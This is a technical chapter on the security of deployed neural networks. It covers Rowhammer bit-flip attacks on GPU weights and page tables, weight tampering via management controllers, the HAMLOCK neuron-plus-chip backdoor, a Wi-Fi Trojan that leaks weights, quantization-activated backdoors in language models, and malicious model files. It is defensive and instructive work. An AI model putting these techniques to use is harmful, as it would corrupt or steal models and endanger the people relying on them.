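Secure boot computes the hash of the firmware and weights as it loads them from flash. The camera then works from a copy in its main memory. If a bit of that copy flips an hour later, secure boot misses it because the signature check has already passed. The file in flash is still correct, so restarting the camera repairs the network and destroys the evidence. Attestation also misses the change if the report contains only the hashes that the camera computed at startup.

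Ordinary programs also run from memory, so they have this weakness too. But a factory camera may run for months between restarts, and a network with a wrong weight keeps producing scores instead of crashing. The camera could rehash its weights every hour, but at one chip a second, up to 3,600 chips could pass under a damaged detector before the next check. The integrity tags on encrypted memory would reveal the change sooner, because the processor checks each block's tag when it reads the block.

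### Hammering memory

An attacker can change a model's weights without permission to write to them. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in long rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading any part of a row activates the whole row, and activating it very often disturbs the cells in nearby rows. If one of those cells loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Engineers call this Rowhammer. The attacking program only reads its own memory, so ordinary access permissions don't stop it.

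Researchers found Rowhammer in the memory of ordinary processors more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it on a separate graphics card. The card was an Nvidia RTX A6000, which has GDDR6 memory and is used in workstations and rented out by cloud companies.

The attack barely worked. The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cells flipped after some 12,300 activations of a neighbouring row within that interval. The memory also has a defence that tracks up to 16 busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early, so the attack has to use more rows than the defence can track. At most about 393,000 activations fit between refreshes, or roughly 16,400 per row when spread over 24 rows, which is not far above the 12,300 needed. Lin and colleagues found eight flips after 30 hours on each of four memory banks (separate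 sections of the memory). They found none on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080 in a laptop.

They then used four of the flips against five published image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The attacker's program and the victim's took turns running on the same card, with error correction off. The victim's software used a memory manager that immediately reuses memory another program has just released, which let the attacker place the weights on a weak cell. For each flip, they made 50 attempts on each model, with a different weight on the weak cell each time. Each set of 50 took about 30 minutes. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy from those attempts for two of the flips, one in the top exponent bit and one in the fraction.

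| Network | Accuracy before | After an exponent flip | After a fraction flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. These results are the worst of 50 attempts, but on average eight bit flips removed more than 99% of the accuracy. The attack had little effect on models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight.

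The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* quotes the team's warning of "catastrophic brain damage" to a model. The description is fair, but such obvious damage limits the attack's usefulness, because a factory would soon notice a crack detector that gave nonsense answers. An attacker who wants the detector to miss one particular flaw needs more control than a single flip at a random weight provides. Lin and colleagues cite other research that used bit flips to plant backdoors, but they didn't do this on the GPU themselves.

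### Error correction and its price

Nvidia responded in July 2025 by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. With ECC, the card stores extra bits computed from the data, which it uses to find a wrong bit. On these cards, one extra byte seems to protect each 16 bytes. ECC can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but it can fail when three are wrong.

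Engineers designed ECC for random faults. On the A6000 it takes up about 6.5% of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. It is off by default on such cards, and some cloud companies let customers switch it off. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, error correction is on automatically in Nvidia's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards that have it built into the memory chips.

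Error-correcting codes (ECC) corrected the isolated bit flips of GPUHammer and would also have stopped the three attacks that followed in 2026. Those attacks are more serious than GPUHammer because they did not alter the model's weights.

### From weights to page tables

A page table translates the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory. It keeps programs apart because a program can't reach memory that its table doesn't list. In GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, a program without special privileges flipped a bit in one entry of its own page table on the graphics card. The entry then pointed to the wrong place in memory, and the attacker used this to gain control of the page tables. With that control, the program could reach the memory of the host, the computer that contains the card, and take over the machine.

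The host computer can protect itself with the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default in the computer's startup settings, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on.

These attacks don't depend on AI. They would work just as well on a card that renders films, and earlier Rowhammer attacks on ordinary processors also targeted page tables. They are still more dangerous to a model than GPUHammer, because an attacker who controls the machine can copy the weights, replace them with a carefully prepared set, or alter the answers before they reach the user. Keeping one program out of another's memory would prevent this, and is one of the oldest requirements in computer security.

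### GPUThor

The Toronto group came back in August 2026 with a much stronger attack. The earlier ones had spent as much effort on decoy rows, which distract the memory's defence, as on the rows next to the target. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to activate the important rows far more often than the decoys. They compared the results with those of the earlier attacks on the same model of card:

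| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | Target | Works with ECC on | Works with IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | weights | no | not relevant |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | page tables | no | no |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | page tables | no | yes |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | page tables | no | no |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | page tables | yes | in one case |

They also tested three other cards from the same generation, Ampere. The A4000 and A4500 had about 73,000 and 75,000 flips per gigabyte, and the A5000 had about 378,000. The best-known attack on ordinary computer memory reaches 550,000. With ECC off, taking over a machine with an A6000 used to take almost 22 hours, mostly to find a usable flip, but GPUThor took about a minute.

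This many flips is a problem for ECC because some of them land in the same block. A bank of the A6000's memory contains about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. If n flips land at random, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 8.4 million chance of sharing a block. GPUHammer found about two flips per bank, which form only one pair, so a double flip (two flips in one block) was extremely unlikely. GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank form about 102 million pairs, which predicts 12 double flips. Lin and colleagues found an average of 13.

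On the A6000 with ECC on, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC could detect but not correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected without reporting an error. Each detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. An attacker could cause one about every hour, and recovery takes about 20 minutes, so the machine would be down almost a quarter of the time. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* gives one reset every two hours, but the paper's count supports the higher rate. After nine detected errors in one bank, the card reports itself as defective. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

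An attacker can also exploit an error that the card detects, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops its programs. During that time, a program can use the corrupted page table. The takeover takes less than one millisecond, but it works only with the IOMMU off. The triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on, because the card did not detect the error.

The team could turn on ECC only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that they defeated it on all four cards. The other three cards belonged to a cloud company that didn't offer the option, so the evidence for them is a count of double and triple flips with ECC off. The A5000 is probably the easiest to attack, since it had 306 of the 387 double flips and both triple flips.

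With ECC on, the attack also needs about four days of preparation on the A6000, by someone who has the card to themselves. It caused no bit flips on seven other types of card that the team rented, including the newer L4 and L40, and the A30, which uses the stacked memory found in most large data-centre GPUs. Those cards may be safe, or they may only need a different pattern of attack. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective", which is fair for most hardware. Root also calls this type of attack largely theoretical, which is harder to accept for a rented A6000, where the team did take control of the host.

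Nvidia published new advice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passed it on to the sites in its network. Nvidia now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, and says ECC alone isn't a complete defence. It also advises customers who need more assurance to use data-centre cards, and all customers to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors. A driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the flaw is in the memory chips. The flaw has no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a company that tracks risks by those numbers could miss it. The team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026.

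Monitoring for errors also has limits. Lin and colleagues report that the card's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and that the card records a triple flip as an ordinary corrected error.

A company can avoid much of this risk by not sharing its GPUs, because all five attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's GPU. Nvidia's confidential computing mode gives each customer at least one whole GPU, which Lin and colleagues say prevents the kind of tampering they did in GPUHammer. The camera is less exposed than a shared server because it runs only signed software, and an attacker would first have to bypass that restriction.

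### Changing weights through the management hardware

Rowhammer is an awkward way to edit a model because the attacker can only use memory cells that happen to be weak, whereas direct access to memory allows any change. In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN report on a demonstration by Eclypsium, a hardware security company with a commercial interest in such findings. Eclypsium changed the weights of a language model while it was running on an Nvidia platform, and the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

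Eclypsium got in through the hardware that runs the data centre. A baseboard management controller is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators restart the server or update its firmware remotely, even when the server is off. A data processing unit is a separate chip that handles work such as networking. Both have far-reaching access to the server. Eclypsium could use the data processing unit to read and change the server's memory, including the weights, in less than a minute.

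The attacker needs to be on a network that reaches one of these devices, and certain security settings have to be off. An Nvidia spokesperson said the scenarios were hypothetical and contained nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says they depend on how customers configure them. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings at CNN's request found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access.

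Nvidia's reply and FitzPatrick's comment both suggest that the attacker gets in by an ordinary route, but what the attacker does next is less ordinary. The altered weights are different numbers among billions, and the model still writes fluent answers, so an investigator would have to compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy to find the change. CNN's report is good evidence that the change is possible, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or how often the altered answers appeared, so we can learn little from it about how precisely an attacker can steer a model.

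Baseboard management controllers, the weak point in this route, have a poor security record. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and nine working exploits. Cybersecurity News describes another flaw, which lets an attacker log in to some controllers remotely without a password. In June 2025 CISA added that flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, reportedly the first for this type of controller. No public report shows attackers using a management controller to change a model.

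### Tampering before installation

Checking a signature on the weights would catch a much smaller change than Eclypsium's, if someone made the change before installation. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes advice from Microsoft and Nvidia for companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. These companies should use a signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published before they test how the model behaves, because testing can't show where a file came from. If a model has no signature, the company should record that as an open risk.

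The article also describes BadEngram, an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe on a built-in memory that some new language models use to recall facts. Changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters was enough to plant a lasting backdoor. Tests of ordinary behaviour may well miss such a change, but even a change this small alters the file's hash.

A signature can't help if the original developer planted the backdoor, for instance by poisoning the training data. It also doesn't verify the chip, which is where researchers put the malicious part in two recent experiments.

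### A backdoor in two halves

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a neural network and the chip that runs it. Suppose the camera's maker orders a custom accelerator and sends the crack detector to the chip company, which has to prepare the network for its hardware. The chip company is the attacker, and it changes the weights of at most three of the network's neurons so that they produce unusually high outputs when a picture contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square. These outputs don't affect the rest of the network enough to make its answer wrong.

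The company also adds two small circuits, which together form a hardware Trojan. The first monitors the outputs of the chosen neurons. It only has to compare a few bits, without doing any arithmetic, because the exponent of a floating-point number shows roughly how large the number is. When the outputs are high, the first circuit signals the second, which adds a large amount to the score of the answer the attacker wants.

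The network recognises the square, which is the difficult part. A chip that had to find the square in the picture by itself would need much more circuitry. Amgain and colleagues also tried an ordinary network with a backdoor from poisoned training data, but its reaction to the trigger was spread over many neurons. None of them switched cleanly from low to high, so a simple circuit had no reliable signal to detect.

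Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) summarises the results. With one altered neuron, the attack succeeded on every triggered picture, across all four image collections and every network the team tried. With several altered neurons, it succeeded about 95% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a few percent at most. On an unaltered chip, the same network misclassified fewer than 1% of the triggered pictures.

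Tools that scan a model for backdoors therefore had nothing to detect. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, look for signs that some pattern makes the model give wrong answers, but this model still answered correctly. Tools that check each incoming picture did about as well as chance, although they caught the same coloured square almost every time when an ordinary backdoor used it. Retraining the network and removing little-used neurons, two common ways to clean a model, did not weaken the attack. In one test the defenders even had real triggered pictures to train on. The network already classified those pictures correctly, so there were no wrong answers for the training to correct, and the retraining strengthened the reaction to the trigger.

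The evidence about the chip is weaker, because Amgain and colleagues didn't try any hardware tests. They say the Trojan is undetectable because it adds as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use, which is less than the normal variation between chips. They argue that hardware tests are impractical, since ordinary test inputs would almost never produce the rare outputs that set off the Trojan, and such a small difference in power is very hard to measure. Both arguments are reasonable, but a specialist in finding Trojans still needs to test them. A buyer with access to the design files could also look for a circuit that reads a few bits from the neurons and can change the final score, since an accelerator has little need for one.

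The attacker must also influence both the network and the chip, which limits the threat to custom chips for small devices. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs. A camera maker who buys a standard chip and installs weights that the chip company has never handled is much safer, because the network would never send the signal that triggers the Trojan. It is therefore useful to require that the chip and the weights come from unrelated suppliers, although an attacker could still supply the altered neurons through a public model they had uploaded.

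Randomized smoothing can make a small trigger harmless without anyone finding it, but it helps little against this trigger, because turning a four-by-four square of pixels from black to white is a change of size 4, far outside the certified radius of 1.16 in the earlier example.

### A chip that broadcasts its weights

A planted circuit can also steal a model, without the measurements and guesswork that eavesdroppers need. Barbaza and colleagues designed a Trojan for chips with both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter. The Trojan reads the weights from the chip's memory and sends them out a little at a time, hidden in the device's normal transmissions.

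Every Wi-Fi transmission, or frame, starts with a fixed pattern called a preamble, which helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The Trojan makes parts of this pattern very slightly weaker. The intended receiver still locks on and notices nothing, but a thief who knows where to look can read one hidden byte from each frame. The number of frames for a whole model is

frames = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

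Leaking a network with 5 million 16-bit weights takes 10 million frames, or less than three hours at 1,000 frames a second. The largest of the four models in the experiment leaked within two hours over a fast, stable connection. The thief can be anywhere within Wi-Fi range, typically 30 to 50 metres indoors.

Some bits arrive wrong, so the Trojan sends the weights repeatedly, and the thief takes a majority vote on each bit. If one bit in 1,000 is wrong, a single copy of the 80 million bits contains about 80,000 errors. With three copies, the vote is wrong only if at least two copies have the same bit wrong. That happens for about three bits in a million, which leaves about 240 errors, and a network may well work normally with that many.

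The camera's existing defences don't stop this. Encrypted storage fails because the accelerator needs the weights in readable form, and the Trojan takes them from the accelerator. Wi-Fi encryption protects the contents of a frame but not the preamble. A firewall has nothing to block because the camera sends no extra traffic and contacts no unfamiliar address.

Barbaza and colleagues built the transmitter on a radio board with a reprogrammable chip, where the Trojan increased the amount of logic by about 1%. The board had no room for an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. They showed that the hidden channel works, but nobody has yet demonstrated it together with an accelerator on one chip. Connecting the channel to the accelerator's memory should be straightforward for a company that designs the whole chip. The thief also has to know the network's architecture.

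### Checking the model and the chip together

No public report describes anyone using Rowhammer, HAMLOCK or the Wi-Fi Trojan against a model outside a laboratory, and Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents with AI accelerators are not widely observed. Companies have better evidence for spending money on firmware updates and locking down management controllers than on defenses against these attacks. But a silent change to a model would be hard to notice, so the absence of reports is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that crashes machines.

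The experiments expose a gap in how companies divide up their testing. One team scans the model on a trusted computer and another tests the chip with standard inputs, but neither test detects a HAMLOCK backdoor. The requirement should therefore be that the buyer tests the final weights on the production chip, and repeats the tests when either changes.

Even then, the tests will probably miss a trigger that only the attacker knows. The factory can do better by continuing to check while the camera is in use, running the same weights on a second chip from an unrelated supplier and comparing the scores. If the camera computes in whole numbers, both chips must produce exactly the same score for the same photograph. Their scores would differ on a photograph with the HAMLOCK trigger, because only one of the chips contains the Trojan. They would also differ if Rowhammer or an intruder had changed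 the weights in the camera's memory enough to affect a score. With floating-point arithmetic, the factory would have to allow for small rounding differences.

The second chip needn't check every photograph. If the factory reruns a random 1% of them and an attacker gets 100 cracked chips past the detector, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 5% it is more than 99%. Nobody can specify the right answer for every photograph, but two unaltered chips with the same weights must give the same answer. The check relies on this, which is the one respect in which a trained network is as predictable as ordinary software.

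A buyer would have to examine the radio signal to find the Wi-Fi Trojan, because it doesn't change any of the answers the buyer could compare. The preamble should be the same in every frame, so the buyer could use a laboratory receiver to look for small variations that an ordinary Wi-Fi test ignores. The attacker can make the variations smaller, but the stolen copy will then have more errors. Chip buyers already have reason to run this test, since earlier Trojans of the same kind leaked encryption keys.

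## Audits of deployed products: the model from training to retirement

A factory may use the same camera for ten years, and a test of the final weights on the production chip covers only one moment in that time. Before the test, the crack detector goes through training, compression and compilation, often at different companies. Afterwards the maker installs it on thousands of cameras, updates it and eventually withdraws it. Firmware follows much the same path, so most of the steps already have a security requirement:

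| Step | What firmware already requires | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | version history for the source code | a source for every example, and a version number for the dataset |
| Training | a repeatable build | training settings, starting random numbers and measured error rates |
| Quantization and compilation | a trusted compiler | a test of the compiled network, because rounding changes its weights |
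| Signing | a signature on the firmware | a signature on every model file, and a link between the original and compiled versions |
| Encryption | a key that differs between devices | protection for a secret that is the same in all of them |
| Installation | a check that the software suits the device | a check that this is the chip and software the maker tested |
| Loading | a signature check | a file format that can't carry code, and limits on the accelerator's access to memory |
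| Monitoring | logs of crashes and failed logins | regular measurement of error rates |
| Update | a retest of the changed code | a new measurement of errors and speed |
| Rollback | rejection of old, vulnerable versions | the same for the compiler and training data |
| Retirement | deletion of keys | deletion of weights, and a list of models derived from them |

Security researchers have audited several of these steps by examining apps, model files and chips that people already use. Their counts measure how common a weakness is, not how often attackers exploit it.

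### Records of the training data

A camera maker can rebuild last year's firmware if it has kept the source code and the compiler. To rebuild a neural network, it needs the training photographs, their labels, the training program with its settings, and the random numbers used to start the training. Without these records it can't tell, for example, which cameras contain a network trained on photographs from a contributor it no longer trusts.

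A bill of materials can hold much of this information. Two widely used formats have added fields for models and datasets, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024. An entry for the crack detector could list the published network that engineers adapted, the version of the photograph collection, the training settings and the measured error rates. It could also include hashes, so that a customer can check that the files match the entry. But the customer normally has to trust the supplier about which photographs were used in training.

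The training software belongs on the list too, because attackers have already targeted it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an attack from late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a popular framework for training neural networks. Someone published a malicious package under the same name as one of PyTorch's own components, and the installation program gave it priority over the real one. The package collected usernames, settings and private files from the computers that installed it. This was an ordinary software attack, and the ordinary defence of installing only packages whose hashes match an approved list works against it.

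### A backdoor that appears after quantization

After training, engineers quantize the network and compile it into instructions for a particular accelerator. A firmware compiler also rewrites code, but it is supposed to preserve the program's behaviour exactly. Quantization changes a network's behaviour slightly, and a malicious supplier can arrange for those changes to combine into harmful behaviour.

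A one-unit detector with invented numbers shows how. It examines pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, and its 8-bit weights have 256 possible levels between −1 and 1, about 0.0078 apart. For one cracked chip, the weighted sum s is 2.3, which gives a score of 0.91. The trigger is a white square of 40 by 40 pixels in a normally black corner of the picture.

The supplier chooses the 1,600 weights for that square so that they add up to zero and each is 0.003 above its nearest level. At full precision, the white square therefore has no effect on the sum, and the detector still finds the crack. Rounding lowers each weight by 0.003, so the white square changes the sum by −1,600 × 0.003 = −4.8. As a result, s falls to −2.5 and the score to 0.08. On ordinary pictures the corner is black, so its weights don't matter, and the rounding errors elsewhere mostly cancel out.

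Smith and Ingram cite research that exploits quantization in both language models and object detectors. In one of these studies, from 2024, Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich relied on the fact that a range of original values rounds to the same compressed value. They trained a language model to misbehave, then retrained it to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The retrained model wrote normal code at full precision, but its compressed version was unchanged by the retraining and still wrote insecure code.

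A buyer who tests the full-precision file will find nothing wrong with it. Its signature is also valid, because the file is exactly what the supplier published. HAMLOCK also makes the running model behave differently from the approved one, but it needs a malicious chip, whereas in this attack the buyer's own uncompromised compiler completes the backdoor.

The buyer should therefore test the compiled network. Backdoor scanners are more likely to work here than with HAMLOCK, because this network itself misclassifies pictures with the trigger. The buyer can also round the weights at random. A weight that lies 0.003 above one level and 0.0048 below the next is rounded down with probability 62% and up with probability 38%, so its average change is zero. Over the 1,600 weights of the square, the changes typically add up to about 0.15 instead of 4.8. Random rounding makes the errors on ordinary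 pictures slightly larger. The buyer also has to choose the random numbers after receiving the file and record them so that the build can be repeated. The calculation is much harder for a deep network, so random rounding can supplement testing but not replace it.

### Signing a model

A downloaded model is often a folder of files. The weights may take up several files, and others describe the layers, how the input is prepared and the names of the possible answers. Signing only the weights would leave the other files unprotected, so someone could reverse every decision by swapping the labels "crack" and "no crack".

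The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a signature format in 2025 that covers the whole folder. The signer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the result as a separate file. The customer's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list to detect changed or missing files. The developer can sign with its own private key or with a short-lived certificate tied to an account, such as an employee's work login. A public log records signatures made with such a certificate, and the developer can watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

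Compiling a model produces a different file, which the original signature doesn't match. The maker has to sign the compiled model and also needs a signed build record listing the compiler, its settings, and the hashes of the input and output files. If the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, another company can repeat the compilation and check whether it gets the same output hash.

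These signatures show only where a model came from, not how it behaves, since even an honest developer may have trained on poisoned photographs. A customer's policy should name the developers whose signatures the customer accepts, because an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own name.

### Model files that contain malware

Some model files can run malware on the computer that loads them. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. An attacker can include commands in those steps, and the computer runs them when it loads the file, even if nobody ever uses the model.

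Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, in early 2024. Hugging Face added protections, but malicious files of the same kind were still turning up a year later. These files are closer to evidence of attacks than most audit results, because somebody had to make and upload each one. But the count doesn't show how many people opened the files, and some of the files may have been researchers' experiments.

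Smith and Ingram partly blame a shortage of alternative formats and the community's focus on performance. One alternative, Hugging Face's safetensors format, stores only arrays of numbers and their descriptions, so loading a safetensors file runs no code from it. A company can require such a format and open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine first. The camera's maker should convert the model to such a format before signing it, so the camera never has to read the riskier ones.

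### Unprotected models in phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)*, which Zhichuang Sun and colleagues presented in 2021, is the best-known audit of model theft. It analysed 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found trained models in 1,468 of them. Of those apps, 41% didn't protect their models at all, so anyone could download the app and copy the model. Many of the others encrypted their models, but the team still extracted models from 66% of the protected apps using fairly simple techniques.

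Those figures are five years old, and they measure how easy the models were to steal, not how many were stolen. Some developers may have left a model unprotected on purpose because it was already public. Encrypted models are vulnerable too, because the app has to obtain the key and decrypt the model. Someone who controls the phone can watch the app obtain the key or copy the decrypted model from memory.

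### A different key for each device

A camera maker has better options for protecting a model than an app developer does, because it can design the hardware. The German chipmaker Infineon and the software company Thistle Technologies announced one such design in 2025. They say it protects the model with a key unique to each device, which is kept in a secure element, a small separate chip built to resist physical attack.

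Camera makers usually encrypt the model once with a model key, then encrypt only that 32-byte key separately for each camera. For 100,000 cameras, the encrypted keys take up 3.2 megabytes, while separately encrypted copies of a 10-megabyte model would take up a terabyte. But a thief who gets the model key out of a single camera can decrypt the model file that all the cameras share.

Secure elements are also too slow to decrypt 10 megabytes of weights for every photograph, so the main chip has to do it. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a method for devices whose processor and accelerator share one memory. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory. A secure part of the chip puts the key directly into a decryption circuit, so the key never appears in memory, and the decrypted weights go into a small area that only the accelerator can read. When an app loads the model, the chip also checks that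 the app's signature matches the one recorded with the model, so another app can't use a stolen copy.

The type of encryption in *Tessera* hides the weights but doesn't by itself detect changes. An attacker without the key can flip a bit of an encrypted weight, and the same bit will be flipped in the decrypted weight. As with Rowhammer, one flip can be enough to ruin the detector's scores. A device that uses this type of encryption also needs the signature check at loading and, if attackers can reach its memory, integrity tags after loading.

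Designers who protect only part of a model sometimes disguise the rest with random noise. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) concerns weaknesses in a version that prepares the noise in advance. One general danger is reusing the same noise. If a chip adds the same random number r to two secrets, a and b, an eavesdropper can cancel the noise by subtracting one result from the other, since (a + r) − (b + r) = a − b.

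The maker should also decide when a device may have the key. Microsoft advises companies to verify a customer's system before releasing models and credentials to it. For the camera, the maker's server should request an attestation report and send the model key only if the report lists a chip and firmware that the maker has tested with this network.

The installation also matters to the device's owner. According to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, Google's Chrome browser installs a 4.27-gigabyte model on suitable desktop computers without asking. Any website with an encrypted connection can then run the model without a consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. TrendAI sells security products, and using the model as intended isn't a security breach. But an administrator who doesn't know the model is there can't inventory it or decide who may use it.

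### Accelerators that act for the wrong program

An accelerator reads and writes main memory, but the operating system's restrictions on programs don't automatically apply to it. A program sends it commands containing memory addresses, and the accelerator fetches the data from those addresses. If nothing checks the addresses, a program can use the accelerator to read or overwrite memory that the program itself isn't allowed to touch.

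The accelerator is then a confused deputy, like the language models that David C described. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example, in which a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept statistics there. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that directory named it as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

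Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, looked for this weakness in accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. To work out how each accelerator receives commands and reaches memory, they built a tool that combines a language model with analysis of the code and its behaviour as it runs. The attack was feasible on six of the seven accelerators. They report that it affects over 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices, presumably counting products that contain one of the six.

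The weakness comes from designing for speed. In slides for a talk on the same work, Danduri explains that the main processor has a separate page table for each program, while the accelerator has a single set that all programs share. The accelerator also receives commands with no record of which program sent them. Vendors made large regions of memory directly accessible to the accelerator so that programs could pass data to it with minimal help from the operating system. Protecting the operating system's memory would therefore still leave one program's data exposed to another.

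Hasan and colleagues found a similar gap in the Nvidia accelerator design they tested. A configuration request in that design is 50 bits long, with two bits for the type of request, 16 for the address and 32 for the data. No bits are left to identify the sender, so the module that receives the request cannot check who made it.

An attacker first needs a program on the device. The camera makes this harder by running only signed software, but Danduri notes that an attacker can use a legitimate program after taking it over, and that a very small memory error is enough. Danduri and Machiry counted devices with the weakness but didn't report any attacks on them. The security company CertiK reports in *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* that it found two flaws in how Android communicates with Google's EdgeTPU accelerator. Google rated one High and the other Critical, and included both in its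 June 2026 security bulletin.

The vendors acknowledged Danduri and Machiry's findings, which are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-66425. One fix is for the driver, the part of the operating system that controls the accelerator, to check every address in a list of commands before passing the list on. Danduri points out that some vendors might first have to open up the secret code that builds those lists. NCC Group (2024) warns more generally that closed designs make customers dependent on the vendor's security practices and make outside checks harder. The other fix is for the accelerator to have the main processor confirm that a program may use an address. Danduri and Machiry simulated a defence that validates accesses on demand, and it added about 15% to the running time.

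Some servers already make this kind of check. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how AMD's server processors keep a table of which memory pages are private to a customer. The IOMMU checks the table whenever a device tries to access memory, and blocks access to private pages, so customers' programs have to copy data through shared pages, which takes time. Newer AMD processors let a device skip the copying if it has first proved its identity and firmware to the customer's system. Accelerator makers mainly have to apply an old requirement, the separation of programs, to a kind of chip that has not had to meet it.

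### Flaws in the servers that run models

Large models run on servers, where another layer of ordinary software decides whose request the model handles next. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes an audit of two popular programs of this kind, vLLM and SGLang, led by Yunze Zhao at the University of Maryland. The team's tool sends many valid requests at once and looks for failures that occur only when requests overlap. It found 16 vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed 10, and four received numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

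In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. In others, the server froze or silently corrupted answers to unrelated questions. Users can easily mistake a corrupted answer for a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes confidently. In ordinary software, an answer that broke the rules would be a sign of a bug. People expect occasional nonsense from a language model, so they are less likely to report corrupted answers, and the bug goes unfixed for longer.

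Cloud companies often separate customers' programs with containers, packages that each hold a program and everything it needs. Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPU. In 2024 and again in 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a serious flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take control of the whole server. In the 2025 case, a setup step with full privileges accepted settings from the customer's container. Both flaws scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and Nvidia released patches. Wiz estimated that over a third of cloud environments had a vulnerable version, a figure that counts exposed systems, not break-ins. Similar mistakes have occurred in other container software, and a customer's model is at risk simply because it runs on the server the attacker has taken over.

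### Monitoring error rates

Once the camera is on the production line, firmware monitoring mainly logs crashes, restarts and failed logins. The crack detector can get worse without causing any of these, for instance because the factory has changed the lamp. Missed cracks also change very little in the share of chips that the detector flags, which is the obvious measure to watch.

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 292 of 10,000 chips, 194 of them correctly. If its miss rate doubles from 3% to 6%, it will flag 286. The number flagged varies by about 17 from one batch of 10,000 to the next by chance, so nobody would notice a drop of six. Even if the share of cracked chips never changed, the factory would need roughly 700,000 chips, or about eight days' production at one chip a second, to be fairly sure of the difference. The share does change, which would hide the drop.

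The factory therefore has to keep measuring the miss rate directly, by X-raying a random sample of the chips that passed. This takes a lot of X-rays because 98% of chips are sound. The factory can also send a few chips with known cracks through the line every day, which costs less.

### Which updates need a new evaluation

Retesting the detector after every firmware update would be expensive and often unnecessary. If an update leaves the compiled model, the accelerator's software and the image preprocessing unchanged, the old error rates still apply. The factory can compare file hashes to check that these are the same. But even a small firmware change, such as a new exposure rule, can alter every photograph the network receives, and the factory then has to measure the error rates again even though the weights are the same.

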